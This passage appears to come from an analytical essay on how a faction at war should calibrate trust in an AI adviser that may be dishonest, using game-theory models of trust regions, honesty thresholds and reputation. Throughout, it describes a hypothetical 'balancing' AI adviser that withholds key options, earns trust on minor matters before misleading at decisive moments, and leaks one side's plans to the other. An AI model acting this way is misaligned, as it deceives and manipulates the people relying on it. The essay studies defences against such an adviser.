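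These advantages are greatest for the first two claims, because North can collect rankings and repeat questions with an ordinary client's access. It can also test some of the adviser's possible reasons by changing the story it tells the adviser. But North usually needs the developer's cooperation to get direct evidence of what the adviser had available when it answered.

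## How far to rely on an adviser that cannot be cleared

Suppose North's tests leave it 75 per cent sure that its adviser is honest. While the war goes on, North has to choose whether to follow the advice, ignore it or follow it within limits. The best choice depends partly on what a dishonest adviser might say, which North doesn't know. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) looked for the best policy in this position and found that the client should generally accept moderate claims and discount extreme ones.

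### The trust region

In their model, an adviser has information about a fact that matters to the decision, such as whether South's flank is open. With probability α the adviser is honest and reports what it believes. Otherwise it may say anything. The client has some information of its own and chooses a rule, σ, that turns each possible report into an action. It judges the rule by its guaranteed payoff:

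V(σ) = α × (expected payoff if the adviser is honest) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff a dishonest adviser could cause)

The rule with the highest V is best. Dworczak and Smolin use the lowest payoff because the client cannot rule out any behaviour, not because they assume that misaligned AI systems intend to do harm.

Suppose North has a 0.55 chance of winning if it holds its line. If it encircles South's army, its chance is 0.85 when South's flank is open and 0.25 when the flank is guarded. Both are equally likely, and only the adviser knows which is true. Without advice, encircling also averages 0.55, so North can expect 0.55 whatever it does. By following an honest adviser, it would encircle only when the flank was open and average 0.70. The most harmful adviser would recommend the reverse, for an average of 0.40. If North follows the advice, its guaranteed payoff is therefore

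V = 0.70α + 0.40(1 − α) = 0.40 + 0.30α

This comes to 0.625 when α is 0.75, so North should follow the advice. When α is 0.4, it comes to only 0.52, so North should ignore it.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that when a client has two possible actions and no information of its own, its best rule is almost always to trust every report or none. But if North has scouts, it can give the adviser's report partial weight. The best rule then has a trust region, a range of reports that North takes at face value. North replaces a report outside the range with one on the boundary, choosing the one that would leave North best off if the original report were true.

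Dworczak and Smolin calculate this region for a doctor who must decide whether to order more tests after an AI system has read an X-ray. North's decision has the same form if attacking an open flank is worth as much as leaving a guarded one alone, and if the scouts' and the adviser's estimates are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. When α is above one half, the lower limit of the region is

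[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

and the upper limit is 1 minus that. With α at 0.75, the region runs from 0.36 to 0.64. Suppose the adviser reports a 95 per cent chance that the flank is open, while the scouts' evidence alone suggests 30 per cent. North treats the report as 64 per cent and combines the two estimates by Bayes' rule:

(0.64 × 0.30) / (0.64 × 0.30 + 0.36 × 0.70) = 0.43

The flank is more likely to be guarded than open, so North stays put. If North had taken the adviser's report at face value, it would have raised its estimate of the chance that the flank is open to 89 per cent and attacked. Under this rule, North will not attack on even the most confident report unless its own scouts put that chance above 36 per cent. North does not need to keep the rule secret, because the calculation already allows for a dishonest adviser that knows it.

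### How likely honesty has to be

When a fact has only two possible values, such as open or guarded, advice about it has no guaranteed value unless the adviser is more than 50 per cent likely to be honest. Below that level, a dishonest adviser can lie just often enough to make its reports worthless. For example, if the probability of honesty, α, is 0.4 and a dishonest adviser lies five times in six, the reports are right 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5 of the time, which is no better than a coin toss.

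The threshold can be much lower when there are more possibilities. Suppose one of ten river crossings is undefended and the adviser says which. By guessing, North would be right 10 per cent of the time. If it always followed the advice, it would be right at least whenever the adviser was honest, so it would benefit if α exceeded 0.10. For N possibilities, Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows.

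North benefits from the lower threshold only if it can act on the extra detail. If it has just two actions and no information of its own, the threshold is

max(G, L) / (G + L)

which is never below one half. G is the gain from encircling in the cases where it beats holding, and L is the loss in the cases where it does not, each weighted by how likely those cases are. If encircling a guarded flank gave North a 0.35 chance instead of 0.25, G would be 0.15, L would be 0.10 and the threshold would rise to 0.60. Encirclement would then be the better bet even without advice, so a dishonest adviser could do more harm by talking North out of it.

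The model also treats α as known, which is a serious weakness here. With evidence that is, as before, ten times as likely from a balancing adviser as from an honest one, the adviser is about 91 per cent likely to be honest if 1 per cent of advisers balance, and North should accept reports between 0.23 and 0.77. If 10 per cent balance, the adviser is only 47 per cent likely to be honest, and North should ignore it.

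### When the adviser wants an even contest

The guarantee covers a balancing adviser because the lowest payoff in the formula allows for every way of misusing the advice, including balancing. But it ensures only that North will do at least as well, on average, as it would alone. If the adviser keeps quiet about an encirclement that North has never considered, North does exactly as well as it would alone, and no rule for interpreting reports can recover the unmentioned plan.

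For a faction that knows its options, the rule may be too cautious. A balancing adviser is not trying to make North lose badly, and what it recommends changes with North's position:

| North's position | Chance if it holds | Chance if it encircles an open flank | Chance if it encircles a guarded flank | Balancer's advice if the flank is open | Balancer's advice if the flank is guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
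| Behind | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Encircle | Hold |
| Slightly ahead | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.25 | Hold | Hold |
| Far ahead | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Hold | Encircle |

When North is behind, the balancer gives the same advice as an honest adviser, and North can safely follow it. When North is slightly ahead, the balancer always says hold, which leaves North with a 0.55 chance. North's chance from following the advice is then 0.70α + 0.55(1 − α), which is never worse than ignoring it. If α is 0.4, following the advice gives North 0.61, while under the cautious rule North would ignore the adviser and get 0.55.

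When North is far ahead, the balancer gives the same advice as an enemy would. The worst-case calculation is then correct, and North should follow the advice only if the adviser is more than two-thirds likely to be honest. A faction that suspects balancing should therefore become more sceptical as its lead grows. This adjustment is dangerous if the adviser secretly favours South, because North would trust an enemy most when North was weakest.

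*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) supports varying trust with the decision. It proves that a client should hand over every decision only if it would agree with the agent's preferences between actions after learning what the agent believes and values. North would disagree with a balancer as soon as encirclement came up. But handing over particular kinds of decision can be rational despite considerable misalignment, if the agent knows enough more than the client. People already delegate in this way to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. The proofs assume that client and agent are both perfectly rational, which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true of AI systems.

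North could also limit how many decisions the adviser influences. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines which details about patients a doctor should show to an AI system that might be hostile. The AI reports how those details relate to the need for a treatment, and its report has to fit what the doctor already knows. A false report can still pass this check. If 40 per cent of patients need treatment, a hostile AI can claim that two-thirds of the other 60 per cent need it instead, which leaves the overall rate unchanged (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4). The doctor would then treat that whole group, although none of them needed it.

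Restricting what the AI sees limits the damage it can do. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the AI sees only a detail that separates 1 per cent of them from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 per cent. The restriction gives less protection when about half of patients need treatment, because the AI can then change the decision for either the small group or the large one. North could similarly let its adviser choose a few minor raids out of hundreds. An encirclement that might end the war is a single decision, so North cannot limit its risk there by giving the adviser only a small share of the decisions.

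### When caution prolongs the war

Discounting strong claims can make a faction miss a winning action. In the example with the scouts, an honest adviser was 95 per cent sure that the flank was open, and North still declined to attack. North would need to be about 93 per cent sure of the adviser's honesty to take even a report of 80 per cent at face value. If South is as cautious with its own adviser, both armies may pass up attacks that would have succeeded. The resulting stalemate would look like a balancing adviser's work even if every report had been honest.

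The problem is worse when a failed attack does more harm than a missed opportunity. Dworczak and Smolin show that a doctor who cares more about getting the decision right for sick patients should trust high estimates of illness more and low ones less. By the same reasoning, an army that cares more about avoiding guarded flanks should trust warnings more and calls to attack less. That may be sensible protection against an enemy, but it helps a balancer if the advice it most wants North to accept is to hold.

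A bold recommendation can even be evidence that the adviser is honest. When North is slightly ahead, the balancer in the table never recommends encirclement, because success would give North too large a lead and failure would put it too far behind. If balancing is the only kind of dishonesty North fears, it can then trust a recommendation to encircle. When North is far ahead, the same recommendation could come from a balancer, since failure would bring the war back to even. Before discounting a recommendation to attack, North should therefore ask whether failure would leave the contest closer than holding would.

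North can check a strong claim instead of rejecting it outright. Dworczak and Smolin suggest sending extreme recommendations for further tests, a second reading or explicit human approval. North could send more scouts to the flank or consult another adviser. This protects it from a trap without ruling out the attack, although South may close the gap while North checks.

### Why good advice on small matters proves little

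Trusting the adviser with small decisions first may not show a faction whose side it is on. In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Sobel (1985) modelled a client who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend, who shares the client's interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Advisers can show that they are reliable only through what they do, so they build a reputation by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. *Honestly Dishonest* summarises the model as showing that the wish to look like a friend can make even an enemy truthful. At some point, an adviser may gain more by exploiting that reputation than by keeping it.

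German counter-intelligence tried this during the Second World War. It captured radio transmitters from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used them to keep sending Moscow accurate and important information, apparently to preserve Moscow's trust until a key moment and then mislead it. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, warned Moscow.

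Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) recount the episode in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*. They turned the same problem into a game of twenty rounds. In each round a sender told a receiver which of two states was true, and the receiver then learned whether the message was a lie. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. In the main version, 20 per cent of the senders were computers that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong and who had to lie in about half the rounds.

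Roughly 27 per cent of senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. Receivers trusted them too much, and these senders did better than the other human senders. Ettinger and Jehiel think that about three-quarters of the players reasoned crudely, as if every message from a human sender had a 50 per cent chance of being a lie. On that assumption, four true messages raise the chance that the sender is a computer from 20 per cent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴), or 80 per cent. But if every human sender waited until the fifth round to lie, the chance would still be 20 per cent after four true messages.

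Only 5 per cent of senders used the tactic when the game ended straight after the important round, and Ettinger and Jehiel could not fully explain why. The results held when senders could lie as often as they liked.

A balancer can earn and keep trust even more easily than Sobel's enemy. It may lose nothing by giving good advice about supplies or a flooded province, because such advice does not decide who wins, and when North is behind, it wants to help anyway. It also does not have to give up its reputation at the decisive moment. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in models of reputation, in which an adviser builds trust and then destroys it by exploiting it. But if a general never hears about an encirclement, he has no lie to catch and may go on thinking well of his adviser, who can withhold news of the next one too.

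North should therefore give credit mainly for good advice at moments when a balancer would have held back. Suppose, as before, that an honest adviser gives good advice at 80 per cent of decisive moments and a balancer at 50 per cent. Each good answer is 1.6 times as likely from an honest adviser as from a balancer, and five in a row are about 10 times as likely. If North began with even odds, those five answers would make it 91 per cent confident in the adviser's honesty, while fifty good answers about supplies might leave its confidence at 50 per cent. Even after five good answers at decisive moments, the adviser could be a balancer waiting for a more important decision than any so far.

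### Wrongly trusting and wrongly dismissing

A client that wrongly trusts its adviser may also learn the wrong lessons from it. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports that an expert who sometimes errs only slows a client's learning, but an adversarial one can steer the client's beliefs in the wrong direction. If a balancer keeps telling North that encirclements fail, North's staff may stop proposing them.

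A faction that dismisses a sound adviser can lose the war as a result if its rival keeps the same one. Suppose again that each army's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, this time with North at 16 and South at 8. Sound advice adds 5 to an army that follows it. If the adviser balances, it still adds 5 to South but takes 3 from North by drawing it away from better plans of its own. If North's staff check every plan before using it, sound advice adds only 3 to North's strength, but a balancer no longer reduces it.

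| What North does while South keeps the adviser | North's chance if the adviser is sound | North's chance if it balances |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Follows it only after checking | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Dismisses the adviser | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If North had to either follow the adviser or dismiss it, it should dismiss it only if it thought balancing more than about 56 per cent likely. Checking the plans is better than following them blindly once that probability passes about 32 per cent, and it is never worse than dismissal. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, too, keeping an adviser is never worse than dismissing it, because the client can always ignore what it says. Dismissing a balancer also does not stop it from helping South.

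These figures leave out the time that checking takes and what the adviser learns from North's questions. In *Trusting a Double Agent* (Grant, 2021), the more one of two rival intelligence organisations trusts an agent, the more inclined the agent is to side against it, because the agent can gain its advantage only at the expense of someone who trusts it. An AI adviser that serves both armies could similarly use North's plans to help South. North can reduce this risk by asking about the ground and the weather without revealing what it intends. Dworczak and Smolin's analysis supports this approach, since their client never gains by telling the adviser what it knows. If North can't get good advice without revealing its plans, it may do better to dismiss the adviser.

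A balancer that profits from serving both armies would also need to keep North as a client. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, which models people whom two rival agencies force to serve both, similarly finds that a double agent lasts only while both agencies think the relationship worth continuing. North might therefore get better advice by threatening to leave than by leaving, provided it has another adviser to turn to.

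South has its own reason to encourage North's suspicions. Persuading North to drop a sound adviser, perhaps by leaking a few of the adviser's worst answers, would raise South's chance from 0.38 to 0.45 in the example. Iraq, by contrast, still used American intelligence after publicly accusing Washington of misleading it.
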